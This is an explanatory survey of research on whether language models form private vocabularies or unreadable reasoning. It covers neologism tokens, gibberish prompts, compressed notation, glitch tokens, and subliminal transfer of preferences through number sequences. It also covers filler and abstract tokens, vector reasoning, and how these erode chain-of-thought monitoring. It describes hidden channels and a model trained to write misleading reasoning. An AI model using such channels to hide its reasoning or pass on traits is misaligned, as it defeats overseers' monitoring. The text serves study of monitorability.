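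min over *E* of E[ *L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻) ]

Here *x* is the request, and the loss *L* falls as the chosen response *y*⁺ becomes more probable relative to the rejected response *y*⁻. Since nothing else changes, the model behaves as before whenever the token is absent.

A frozen model can respond to a new word because the word draws on what the model has already learned. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) describes a new token's embedding as a weighted mixture of existing embeddings. Neologism learning therefore finds a new way to trigger something the model can already do, rather than teaching it a new skill.

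In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues made a token for what Gemma, a Google model, considers a good response. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them, and the researchers trained the token on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the token to ask for "extremely" good responses, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gave most responses a 4. The outputs also showed some of what the token meant to the model. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for a good tiramisu recipe and refused to give any recipe when asked for a bad one.

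### The word "lack"

The best-known result of this method concerns an ordinary English word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new token for Gemma-3-4B-IT, a later version of the model, until the token made it give one-sentence answers. When they asked the model for ten synonyms of the token, its reply included "no", "absence", "void" and "lack", along with a made-up claim that the token was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without".

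The researchers tried "lack" in place of the new token because the word seemed unrelated to one-sentence answers. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma reduced the method to "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never encountered the new token, and its median response fell from 37 sentences to four.

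Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that a model treats as equivalent to another although people see no such link. The word clearly affects the model's behaviour on average across many questions. It is less certain that people would fail to work out the meaning. "Lack" normally means that something is missing, so someone asked for a "lack answer" might well guess that they should leave things out. The claim that only machines make this link rests on the researchers' own sense of English, and asking people what they expected the phrase to do would be a stronger test.

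Gemma's weights had not changed, and Gemini had no connection to the experiment, so both models must have responded to "lack" this way before the new token was introduced. Ordinary training can therefore leave a model with an unexpected response to a familiar word. But the researchers supplied the word in the prompt, and neither model had started using "lack" to mean "be brief" in its own reasoning.

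### Testing a meaning by substitution

A model's description of a token may be a fabrication, like the Ancient Greek etymology. Hewitt and colleagues therefore test descriptions by what they call plug-in evaluation. They replace the token in the prompt with the description and measure how much of the trained behaviour remains:

gap closed = (score with the description − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

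For "lack", the training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so the gap closed is (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or about 65%.

The researchers trained tokens for seven behaviours and tested two kinds of description, a single synonym and a longer instruction that Gemini wrote after reading Gemma's answers to twelve questions about the token. The table gives the percentage of the gap that each kind closed. Values above 100 mean the behaviour was stronger than in the training examples.

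| Trained behaviour | New token | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

Most single words captured little of the trained behaviour. The best synonym for one-sentence answers was "statement", which people would also find reasonable. "Unrivaled", a stranger synonym, closed a quarter of the gap for flattery. "Record" had no effect on the number of sentences, and asking for a "detailed" answer made responses slightly shorter than usual.

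Some of the synonyms seem to come from the word whose embedding the token started with. The token for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The token for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These words barely increased the use of "like", so they may reflect what remained of the starting word rather than what the token learned to do.

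A high score also does not prove that a description is right. The longer description of the token for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, to cut answers short, or to write random characters. It closed 127% of the gap because a random string counts as a bad answer, but the training examples were factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. Plug-in evaluation measures only the behaviour a message causes, which Andreas and colleagues distinguish from the belief it justifies.

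The new tokens themselves pass all three tests for a private concept, though they pass the last one almost by construction. They have consistent effects, and nobody could recover their meanings from ordinary usage because they have none. But the researchers chose the meanings and can state each one in a phrase.

Hewitt and colleagues trained another token on responses that a stronger Gemini model scored as more probable than a reference response. People can understand this definition, but they would struggle to tell by eye which responses meet it. Gemma's responses met it 67% of the time with the token, and 28% of the time with five examples instead. With the token, 63% of its responses were also short, so the token may partly have meant "short".

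Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B, an open model. A token for short answers reduced the average length from 303 words to 53, closing 95.5% of the gap. A token for answers suited to children closed 69.2%, but only 23.4% when the two tokens were used together. Plain English instructions worked about as well for short answers and better for child-friendly ones, so neither token achieved anything that words could not.

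When Park and colleagues asked about the child-friendly token, the model sometimes produced words that do not exist, such as "Poornessily", which it explained as making things simple for everyone. The researchers suspect that the model produced these words, which resemble private vocabulary, because it was attempting to output the new token without having been trained to do so. They left it to later work to test whether the invented words have any consistent use or effect.

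Hewitt and colleagues had prevented their model from writing its new tokens, but a private concept in a chain of thought would require a model to write the token as well as respond to it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) allows this by also training the list of numbers the model uses to score the token as a possible output. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) gives a few examples with the invented words "wug" and "wugs", for which the researchers trained only the embeddings. A small Qwen model could write these tokens in suitable places, with the singular after "one small" and the plural after "two small". Models can therefore use a token whose meaning comes entirely from a few thousand numbers, at least when someone has deliberately trained those numbers.

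### Gibberish that works like a prompt

Whole strings can also affect models in ways that readers would not expect. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that look like gibberish but make a model respond as it would to a readable prompt. To compare a readable prompt *p*\* with a candidate *p*, they measured how much less probable the model's usual responses *d* became under the candidate:

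*D*(*p*\* ‖ *p*) = E[ log *P*(*d* | *p*\*) − log *P*(*d* | *p*) ]

The average is over responses to the readable prompt. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, so a lower value means a closer match.

Researchers generated 100 responses from Vicuna, an open model, to each of 100 prompts. They then showed GPT-4 the responses and asked it to guess a prompt that could have produced them. A search that started from GPT-4's guess found a string closer to the original prompt than the guess was in about 92% of comparisons. One of the prompts was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4 from the original. The search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which had a divergence of 3.7.

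That string contains the English words "aerate soil" and "ways", as well as "két", which is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess had left out the number. Someone who knew the right languages could work out much of the request from the ordinary meanings of these pieces, but they probably couldn't interpret the rest of the string.

The other tokens in the gibberish strings also affect the model's responses. Melamed and colleagues found that replacing a single token with an unknown-token marker generally changed the responses more for these strings than for readable prompts. Many strings also worked on other companies' models, so their effect is unlikely to be a quirk of one model's weights. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave its top rating to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro and 62 of 100 from GPT-4 itself, but only 36 of 100 from Claude 3 Haiku.

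Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, ran a similar search for garbled versions of short passages that two models could translate back into the original. They then tested whether other models could answer questions about the garbled versions. One set of passages gave facts about things that do not exist, so that models could not answer from memory, and another was 100 simple maths problems. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the original words and added special characters.

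Five models not used in the search answered 98% of the factual questions correctly from the original passages, 80% from the garbled versions and 54% from the shuffled words. On the maths problems, they scored 88%, 54% and 27%. The garbled versions therefore preserved more information than the shuffled words did, but they lost much of it when a problem depended on how several facts fitted together.

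Most of the surviving information seems to have come from ordinary words. Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time and found that those also in the original passage tended to matter most. When they barred the original words from the search, the results became much worse. The model's activations also grew more similar to those for the original passage after it processed the question, which suggests that the question helped it put the keywords in order. The importance of the keywords is consistent with the finding about token replacement, since a token can matter more than its counterpart in a readable prompt but less than the keywords around it.

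However, models may process such strings differently from normal text. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) summarises earlier research in which machine-made prompts often took different paths through a model's layers than comparable natural text did. This is consistent with some private use of the odd tokens, but it could also happen because the model has to extract words from noise.

The strings affect what models do, but the evidence that models use the odd tokens consistently is weak. In a private vocabulary, the same odd token would have to make the same contribution in many different strings. Duan and colleagues found a hint of this consistency. Models they trained on garbled maths problems solved 31.8% of new garbled problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the readable versions. The models trained on garbled problems may have learned what some odd tokens stand for, or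 they may just have become better at ignoring them.

### Compression that people struggle to read

Models can also write text that is hard for people to read, without any search or further training. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress long documents for another model and told them that human readability did not matter. The models replaced sentences with abbreviations, arrows, emojis and words from several languages. The researchers call the result BabelTele and report that it preserved 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length.

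Perplexity measures how unusual a text is to a language model, and it is higher when the model predicts each successive token less well. Across eight models, perplexity was 14 to 22 times as high for BabelTele as for the original documents. For ordinary summaries, it was within about 18% of the perplexity of the originals.

They also gave ten passages, each with three multiple-choice questions, to paid university students and to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The students did worse with the compressed versions than with the originals, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high. This comparison is valuable because few studies of strange text test human readers. But it measures how well students read an unfamiliar notation, and they might have done better with practice or knowledge of more languages.

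How well models could read BabelTele depended on which model had written it. On questions about long passages, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models kept 96–98% of their usual accuracy when GPT-5.4 had compressed the text, but only 74–79% when Kimi had. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 shortened documents less than any other model, which may partly explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues did not find that BabelTele was hard for all other models to read, as would be expected of a code that depended on one model's private habits.

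BabelTele is better described as dense shorthand than as a set of private concepts, although it does affect the answers a model gives. Its symbols and foreign words mostly seem to keep their usual meanings, and each model makes up its notation as it goes, without an agreed list of codes. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* treats BabelTele as a sign that models already have some potential for language drift, since a prompt alone was enough to produce it. Whether reinforcement learning would push a model towards such text when nobody asks for it is a separate question.

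### Glitch tokens

Some tokens have strange effects because the model never learned what to do with them. Developers create the tokenizer separately from the model, so a string that was common enough to get its own token may hardly occur in the model's training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found these "glitch tokens", of which "SolidGoldMagikarp" is the most famous, in a wide range of models.

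A glitch token in a prompt can make a model repeat itself, write nonsense or change the subject. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), these tokens often have abnormal embeddings, such as unusually short ones. *GlitchProber* (2024) links glitch tokens to abnormal activity inside the model and shows that adjusting the activations in its middle layers can repair some of the outputs.

Ordinary text has done little or nothing to shape the embeddings of glitch tokens or of the tokens used in neologism learning, and both kinds of token change the model's behaviour in ways that no reader would predict. But Hewitt and colleagues trained each neologism token until it produced a particular behaviour, whereas glitch tokens have had almost no training. Glitch tokens affect the model without standing for any distinction, so they fail the test of consistent use. A bizarre reaction to a single token is therefore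 poor evidence of a private meaning until someone shows that the reaction follows a rule.

### Number sequences that pass on a preference

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the remaining sequences. The student never sees the instruction about cats, yet it often names cats when asked for its favourite animal.

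*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that a preference for cats transferred strongly in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and rules out the training procedure as the source. The preference must therefore come from something in the teacher's numbers.

The strength of subliminal learning depends heavily on the details of training. Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, and concluded that it was an artefact of the method. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this conclusion was too strong, because training all the weights also produced strong transfer when the student was given 500,000 sequences. With 25,800 sequences, the student answered "cats" 3% of the time when all its weights were trained and 87% of the time with the smallest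 possible add-on.

The effect is still fragile in other ways. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. In one setting, the student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when its general instructions were the same as during training, but in only 13% when the instructions were blank. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and that it failed to transfer a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans.

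Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must share a base model for transfer to occur. This suggests that the numbers do not refer to cats in a generally understandable way, because such numbers should work on any capable student. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different base models, but it was weak. Related methods produce transfer between models more easily. In one, called "phantom transfer", the teacher answers ordinary questions and the researchers remove all references to its favourite subject. Later investigations found that subtle traces of the subject remained, and that people and other models could often spot them. Phantom transfer therefore relies on faint hints in ordinary language, which pure number sequences do not contain.

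One of several proposed explanations for the original effect is that tokens become entangled. A model has far more tokens than dimensions, so it cannot raise the probability of each token independently. If an instruction raises the probability of "owl", it also slightly raises the probability of certain numbers. Training a student to produce those numbers then raises the probability of "owl". This would explain why the effect requires a shared base model, since another model would have different entanglements.

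*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested this idea by replacing the list of numbers that a trained student uses to score the preferred word as an output. The preference disappeared completely when the replacement had no overlap with the lists for related words, and more of it generally returned as the overlap increased. However, the effect was small for number sequences, so entanglement may not be the main way they carry preferences.

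Another explanation points to the rare positions in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. Nief and colleagues note that hiding these positions from the student during training eliminates the effect. A third explanation is that the teacher's instruction acts like a push along one direction in its activations, which the student learns to reproduce. The experiments in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* are consistent with this. Students trained to match the teacher's activations on 500 randomly chosen dimensions acquired nearly the full preference, and they largely lost it only when they had a single dimension to match. The signal is thus simple but spread widely across the activations. These explanations may well be compatible, since a push along one direction would change the teacher's choice of number mainly where two choices were almost equally likely.

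Subliminal learning is the clearest case here of models passing information through text in which people cannot see it. The preference for cats appears only as a slight bias across thousands of number sequences, and no particular number serves as a private word for "cat". The student model acquires the preference through changes to its weights during training, not by understanding a sequence in a prompt. This resembles steganography more than a meaning shift, although nobody has to intend to hide anything.

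With suitable tools, people can sometimes recover this kind of hidden information. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that searches for a readable prompt that would account for a set of training data. The researchers applied it to pairs of better and worse responses, which another team's method had selected to pass on traits such as sycophancy without stating them. Unlike the number sequences, these pairs can influence student models built on different base models. SALVE recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait.

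## Experiments with reasoning steps that have no assigned meaning

In neologism learning, researchers choose what a new token should mean. They can also add tokens with no assigned meaning to a model's vocabulary and train the model to write them before it answers. A private concept could arise more easily in these blank tokens than in English words, because they have no human meaning to interfere with it. But blank tokens might also improve answers just by giving the model more positions at which to compute. It therefore helps to know first how much models gain from text with no content.

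### Filler tokens

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with rows of periods and found that commercial models gained nothing from them. Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that small transformers can learn to use the periods, but only with specially designed training and on tasks whose parts can be computed in parallel. Larger models later began to benefit without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites tests by Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

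Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, told 13 models to answer immediately and inserted a sequence before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a list of animals. The sequence was the same for every question, so it contained no information about any particular problem. They use the term "invisible reasoning" for computation that affects the answer but leaves no interpretable trace in the text.

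With the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 46% to 57% on multi-step arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on four-digit multiplication. Some models did not improve significantly. Counting was the best filler for Opus 4.5, but it did not help the open model Qwen3-235B with multiplication. A list of animals did help Qwen3-235B count variables in code. The filler that works therefore depends on the model and the task, and people could not predict it from what the words mean.

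Baherwani and colleagues also told Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of the answer whenever the product was odd. With filler, it did so for 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5% without filler, and its multiplication was no less accurate on the other problems. The hidden computation here is simple, since a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd. Filler gave no significant gain on two harder rules.

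Brauer and colleagues examined the activations of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while the models processed the filler. One question was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. At each dot, in each layer, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step early to show which token the activations would produce if the model stopped there. The first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, it had usually retrieved both numbers but failed to add them.

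To test whether the model relies on this content, they used pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. They copied the stored results at the dots from the first question into the second. With 100 dots, this raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

The model uses the dots in its computation, but they are not a vocabulary because the token "." has no consistent use. One dot can help to hold tungsten's number and the next dot carbon's. The hidden content is also familiar to people. An automatic procedure, in which a language model interpreted the decoded tokens, recovered the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases. However, Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with clear intermediate values, and decoding may be harder when nobody knows what to look for.

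In one of the multiplication tests by Baherwani and colleagues, filler tokens still helped when their positions had no access to the question. Extra tokens change how a model distributes its attention, and that alone may improve some answers.

The same researchers came closer to a private token when they rewarded Qwen3-235B for reaching the right answer through text that would mislead its untrained version. The model learned to state the correct answer, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong one. The untrained version followed the argument to its wrong conclusion, while the trained model returned to the first answer. "Wait" normally signals that the preceding text may be wrong, but here it came to mark an answer to keep. This change did not arise by itself, because the reward explicitly favoured misleading text. Replacing "wait" with a neutral word would show whether the model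 responds to the word or only to the position of the first answer.

### A vocabulary of 64 blank tokens

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) let the model choose which tokens to write before answering, whereas researchers usually fix the text in filler experiments. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 tokens with random embeddings to the model's vocabulary, labelled A, B, C and so on. The model writes a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens in place of a written chain of thought, then answers in ordinary language.

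Training begins with a warm-up of three rounds, each in two phases. In the first phase, the model receives a problem *x*, a written chain of thought *c*, a sequence of abstract tokens *z* and the correct answer *y*. The abstract tokens can read the problem and the written reasoning, but the answer can read only the problem and the abstract tokens. Anything the answer takes from the written reasoning therefore has to pass through *H*, the activations at the abstract tokens:

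*I*(*c*; *y* | *x*, *z*) ≤ *I*(*c*; *H* | *x*, *z*)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another. In the first round, *z* is a random sequence, so its tokens contain no information about the reasoning, and the activations have to hold all of the reasoning. In later rounds, the model writes *z* itself.

In the second phase, the researchers remove the written reasoning and have the model produce abstract tokens from the problem alone. They then train the model on those tokens followed by the correct answer.

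Reinforcement learning comes after the warm-up. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scores the answers from 0 to 10. Attempt *k*, with score *R*ₖ, then receives an advantage:

*A*ₖ = (*R*ₖ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

If the advantage is positive, training makes both the abstract tokens and the answer more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to how it behaved at the end of the warm-up, but nothing rewards the model for using a token in a way people could follow.

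The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on 500 maths problems and on questions that require facts from several documents. The token counts include the answer.

| Training | Maths accuracy (%) | Maths tokens | Document score (F1) | Document tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 1,205 | 51.1 | 527 |
| Identical pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 | 49.0 | 173 |
| Answers only | 85.8 | 394 | 51.3 | 331 |
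| Written reasoning and reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 | 58.1 | 735 |
| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 | 118 | 49.0 | 149 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0 | 173 | 53.7 | 174 |
| Abstract tokens, both stages | 90.8 | 144 | 58.8 | 171 |

After both stages, the model came within two points of written reasoning on the maths problems while using 11.6 times fewer tokens. It did slightly better on the document questions. Two other Qwen models and IBM's small Granite model showed a similar pattern. Without the warm-up, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored below the untrained model, which suggests that useful sequences of blank tokens are hard to find by trial and error.

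The savings were smaller on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The abstract version solved 24.4% of the problems with an average of 3,438 tokens, compared with 25.6% and 9,343 tokens for written reasoning. Since the model can write at most 128 abstract tokens, more than 3,300 of the 3,438 must have been ordinary text. On hard problems, it seems to have done much of its reasoning in words.

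The row for pause tokens is weak evidence that the abstract tokens do more than take up space, because the model with pause tokens had neither the warm-up nor the reinforcement learning. Varying the size of the vocabulary from one token to 512 gives a better comparison. Performance generally improved up to about 64 tokens and then levelled off or declined. With only one token, sequences can differ only in length, so the improvement suggests that the model benefits from having different tokens to choose from, though it does not show that each token has a meaning.

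### What the token frequencies show

In English and many other languages, a few words are very common and most are rare. Zipf's law describes the pattern roughly as a power law, in which the frequency of the word at rank *r* is

*f*(*r*) ∝ 1/*r*^α

With α close to 1, the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second most common. Ramji and colleagues started with all 64 tokens equally frequent. After the warm-up, the model used some tokens more than others, and during reinforcement learning token F became far more frequent than the rest. The final frequencies resembled a power law. The researchers take this as a sign that the model reuses some tokens for common concepts and uses others only for rarer ones.

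This may be true, but the curve is weak evidence for it. Random typing that includes spaces also produces "words" whose frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law. And 64 tokens are too few to reliably distinguish a power law from other steep curves.

Uneven use can also be a side effect of reinforcement learning, which can give a model strong preferences among tokens that hardly help it. When Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on multiplication and let it write its own filler, the model settled within about 30 training steps on colours, fruits and the words of the NATO alphabet. Compared with using no filler, this filler raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by only about one percentage point.

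Ramji and colleagues also shuffled the abstract tokens before the model answered. Accuracy on the maths problems fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, below that of the model trained on answers alone. Before reinforcement learning, shuffling had lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points. They see this as compelling evidence that the model learned to combine the tokens, much as people combine words in a language. The order clearly matters, but it can matter even when the tokens have no meaning for the task. In experiments by Brauer and colleagues, a scrambled count or alphabet helped DeepSeek V3 about ten points less than an orderly one on simple additions, although neither was related to the question. Shuffling may simply disrupt the model by giving it an unfamiliar sequence.

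To show that token F stands for one concept, researchers would have to study that token by itself, as in the invented case of "tidy". They could predict where it will appear in new problems, then replace it with an equally frequent token, leaving the length and everything else unchanged. If token F meant that a quantity has to be halved, for example, removing it should cause the model to miss that step, not just lower its overall accuracy, and inserting it elsewhere should cause an unnecessary halving.

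Ramji and colleagues did not run such a test, and they leave the study of individual concepts to future work. Their abstract tokens, like those in neologism learning, have no ordinary usage, so they automatically meet the criterion that a token's meaning can't be recovered from ordinary usage. The sequence as a whole affects the answer, but it is unknown whether the model uses any single token consistently.

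The method provides unusually good material for testing whether the abstract tokens have consistent meanings. During the later rounds of the warm-up, the model writes abstract tokens alongside a written solution to the same problem. Researchers could use these pairs as parallel texts and check whether a token regularly accompanies a particular kind of step. If it did, they could translate the token, and its concept would no longer be private.

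### Vectors instead of tokens

Models that reason in neuralese, in Schulz's strict sense, do not choose a token at all. Let *h*ₜ be the last-layer activations at step *t*, and *e*(*z*ₜ) the embedding of the token that a model would normally choose from them. The usual next input is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *e*(*z*ₜ)

Abstract Chain-of-Thought works in the same way, with a choice of 64 tokens. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, which uses the activations instead:

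*x*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ

Training gradually replaced the model's written steps with vectors. One choice among 64 tokens conveys at most six bits, so a full sequence of 128 tokens conveys at most 768 bits. A single vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits, though a model is unlikely to use more than a small part of that.

A successor from August 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer, combines the two. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, explains that it writes a token at every step but also passes on the last-layer activations, using a learned gate *g* to mix them:

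*x*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*h*ₜ, *e*(*z*ₜ))

With this feedback, a model with a billion parameters wrote shorter chains of thought on maths problems without losing accuracy, but the chains were no longer shorter once the model was trained to follow instructions.

For the study of private concepts, the main difference between reserved tokens and vectors is that the tokens form a fixed list. Researchers can count every use of token F, tabulate the problems in which it occurs, swap it for token G and let others repeat the experiment with the same list. Two vectors are rarely identical, so researchers must decide which ones belong together before they can count them, and sparse autoencoders show how much such groupings can depend on the tool. Researchers can still edit vectors and sometimes decode them into familiar steps, as they have done with models that reason in vectors.

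But even a complete dictionary of the reserved tokens could miss part of the reasoning, because the activations at those tokens also hold information that later steps can use. In the first round of the warm-up, the tokens were random, so the activations had to hold this information.

### Recurrent depth and GPT-6 Astra

Recurrent depth lets a model do more computation before it writes each token. Raschka illustrates it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 layers. The model runs all 22 layers, then feeds the resulting activations through the same layers again before choosing a token. The activations therefore pass through 44 layers in sequence, but the model stores weights for only 22.

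A research model from 2025 takes this further. It has two initial layers, four layers that it repeats and two final layers. If *s*ᵢ is the result of loop *i* and *e* is the output of the initial layers, each loop computes

*s*ᵢ₊₁ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ)

where *R* stands for the four repeated layers. The developers varied the number of loops during training so that users could choose it later. With 64 loops, the activations pass through 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 layers before the model writes a token. On a test of common sense, performance largely levelled off after about eight loops, while maths and programming benefited from more.

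Unlike Coconut, a looped model chooses an ordinary token at the end of every step. It can still write a chain of thought, though looping may reduce how much reasoning it needs to write down.

The claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth comes from the press. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* appeared on 1 September 2026, two days before the model's release. According to Hashim, the article's source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. Kahn stated as fact that OpenAI had used the method for part of the model, and reported that OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the reasoning legible.

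OpenAI's own statements are more guarded. Pachocki's post put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's but neither confirmed nor denied recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for details, the company referred it back to the post. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor but does not mention recurrent depth. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed this and that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's figure.

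Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's Tomek Korbak likewise attributed the decline in Astra's monitorability to models becoming more intelligent. But architecture can still contribute. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. They treat this ability as a rough sign that a model will be harder to monitor. Their summary does not connect the finding to Astra.

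Much of the alarm was about models that might follow Astra. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organisation Redwood Research, who did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models but worried that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. For a sense of scale, going from one loop to 64 makes the 2025 research model more than 30 times as deep without adding any weights, while Astra, by Pachocki's figure, is at most twice as deep as GPT-4.

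## Theory and small training runs: when rewards let language drift

In the experiments with filler and blank tokens, researchers deliberately replaced ordinary reasoning with something else. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller ask whether outcome-based reinforcement learning alone can change a model's language, without anyone choosing to replace it. They prove three theorems about what the reward allows and train three small models to see what happens in practice.

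In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues observed that rewards changed the meanings of words in systems simpler than reasoning models. They trained small networks to play games in which one network refers to an object and another has to identify it. Those networks earned rewards for communicating, whereas a reasoning model writes its chain of thought mainly for its own use.

### Drift as a distance from human language

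Sullivan and Koller imagine a fixed distribution *P* of human language. For a prompt *x*, it gives the probability that human writers would produce a particular chain of thought *z* followed by an answer *y*. The model π assigns its own probability to the same pair. Language drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model, averaged over prompts:

LD(π) = E[ D_KL( *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) ‖ π(*z*, *y* | *x*) ) ]

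For a single prompt, the divergence is

Σ *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) ln( *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) / π(*z*, *y* | *x*) )

where the sum covers every possible chain of thought and answer. The divergence is large if the model almost never writes something that people write fairly often. Nobody can calculate it for a real model, because nobody has the full distribution of human language. The proofs only require that this distribution exists and gives every possible text some probability, however tiny.

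### The three theorems

In this setting, a model's expected reward is the probability that it gives the correct answer:

*R*(π) = E[ π(*y* | *x*) ], where π(*y* | *x*) = Σ_z π(*z* | *x*) π(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The formula adds up the probabilities of all the chains of thought that end in the right answer, whatever their style.

The first theorem is that drift has no upper limit under this reward:

sup LD(πₙ) = ∞

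Here sup means the least upper bound over all training runs in which the expected reward never falls. To prove it, Sullivan and Koller construct an extreme model π\*, which always writes the chain of thought that people would be least likely to write and then gives the best answer. They blend it with the starting model π₀ in growing proportions:

πₙ = (1/(*n* + 1)) π₀ + (*n*/(*n* + 1)) π\*

As *n* increases, the reward never falls, but every ordinary chain of thought becomes less and less probable, so the drift grows without limit.

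The extreme model doesn't need its chain of thought, so in the invented rail example it could write "lantern lantern lantern" and still give the correct arrival time. Real models often do need the text. The proof also counts any sequence of models whose reward never falls as a training run, even if no training method would produce it. It therefore shows that drift is compatible with the reward, but not that drift will happen or that a drifted language could be useful.

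The second theorem concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, including their chains of thought. Here there is a finite number γ such that

sup LD(πₙ) ≤ γ

This training reduces the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts the examples. Cross-entropy equals the divergence from the examples to the model plus a constant, so the model never ends up further from the examples than it began. Because the examples are a fixed distance from human language, the model cannot move arbitrarily far from it.

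However, γ may be enormous. Divergences don't obey the triangle inequality as distances do, so the proof uses the largest ratio between any text's human probability and its probability among the examples. This ratio could be extremely large for long texts. The theorem would also hold if the examples were written in an unreadable style, and the model would learn to imitate them.

The third theorem links drift to reward. For every cap ε on drift, there is a higher cap δ that allows a better score:

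max *R*(π) subject to LD(π) ≤ δ  >  max *R*(π) subject to LD(π) ≤ ε

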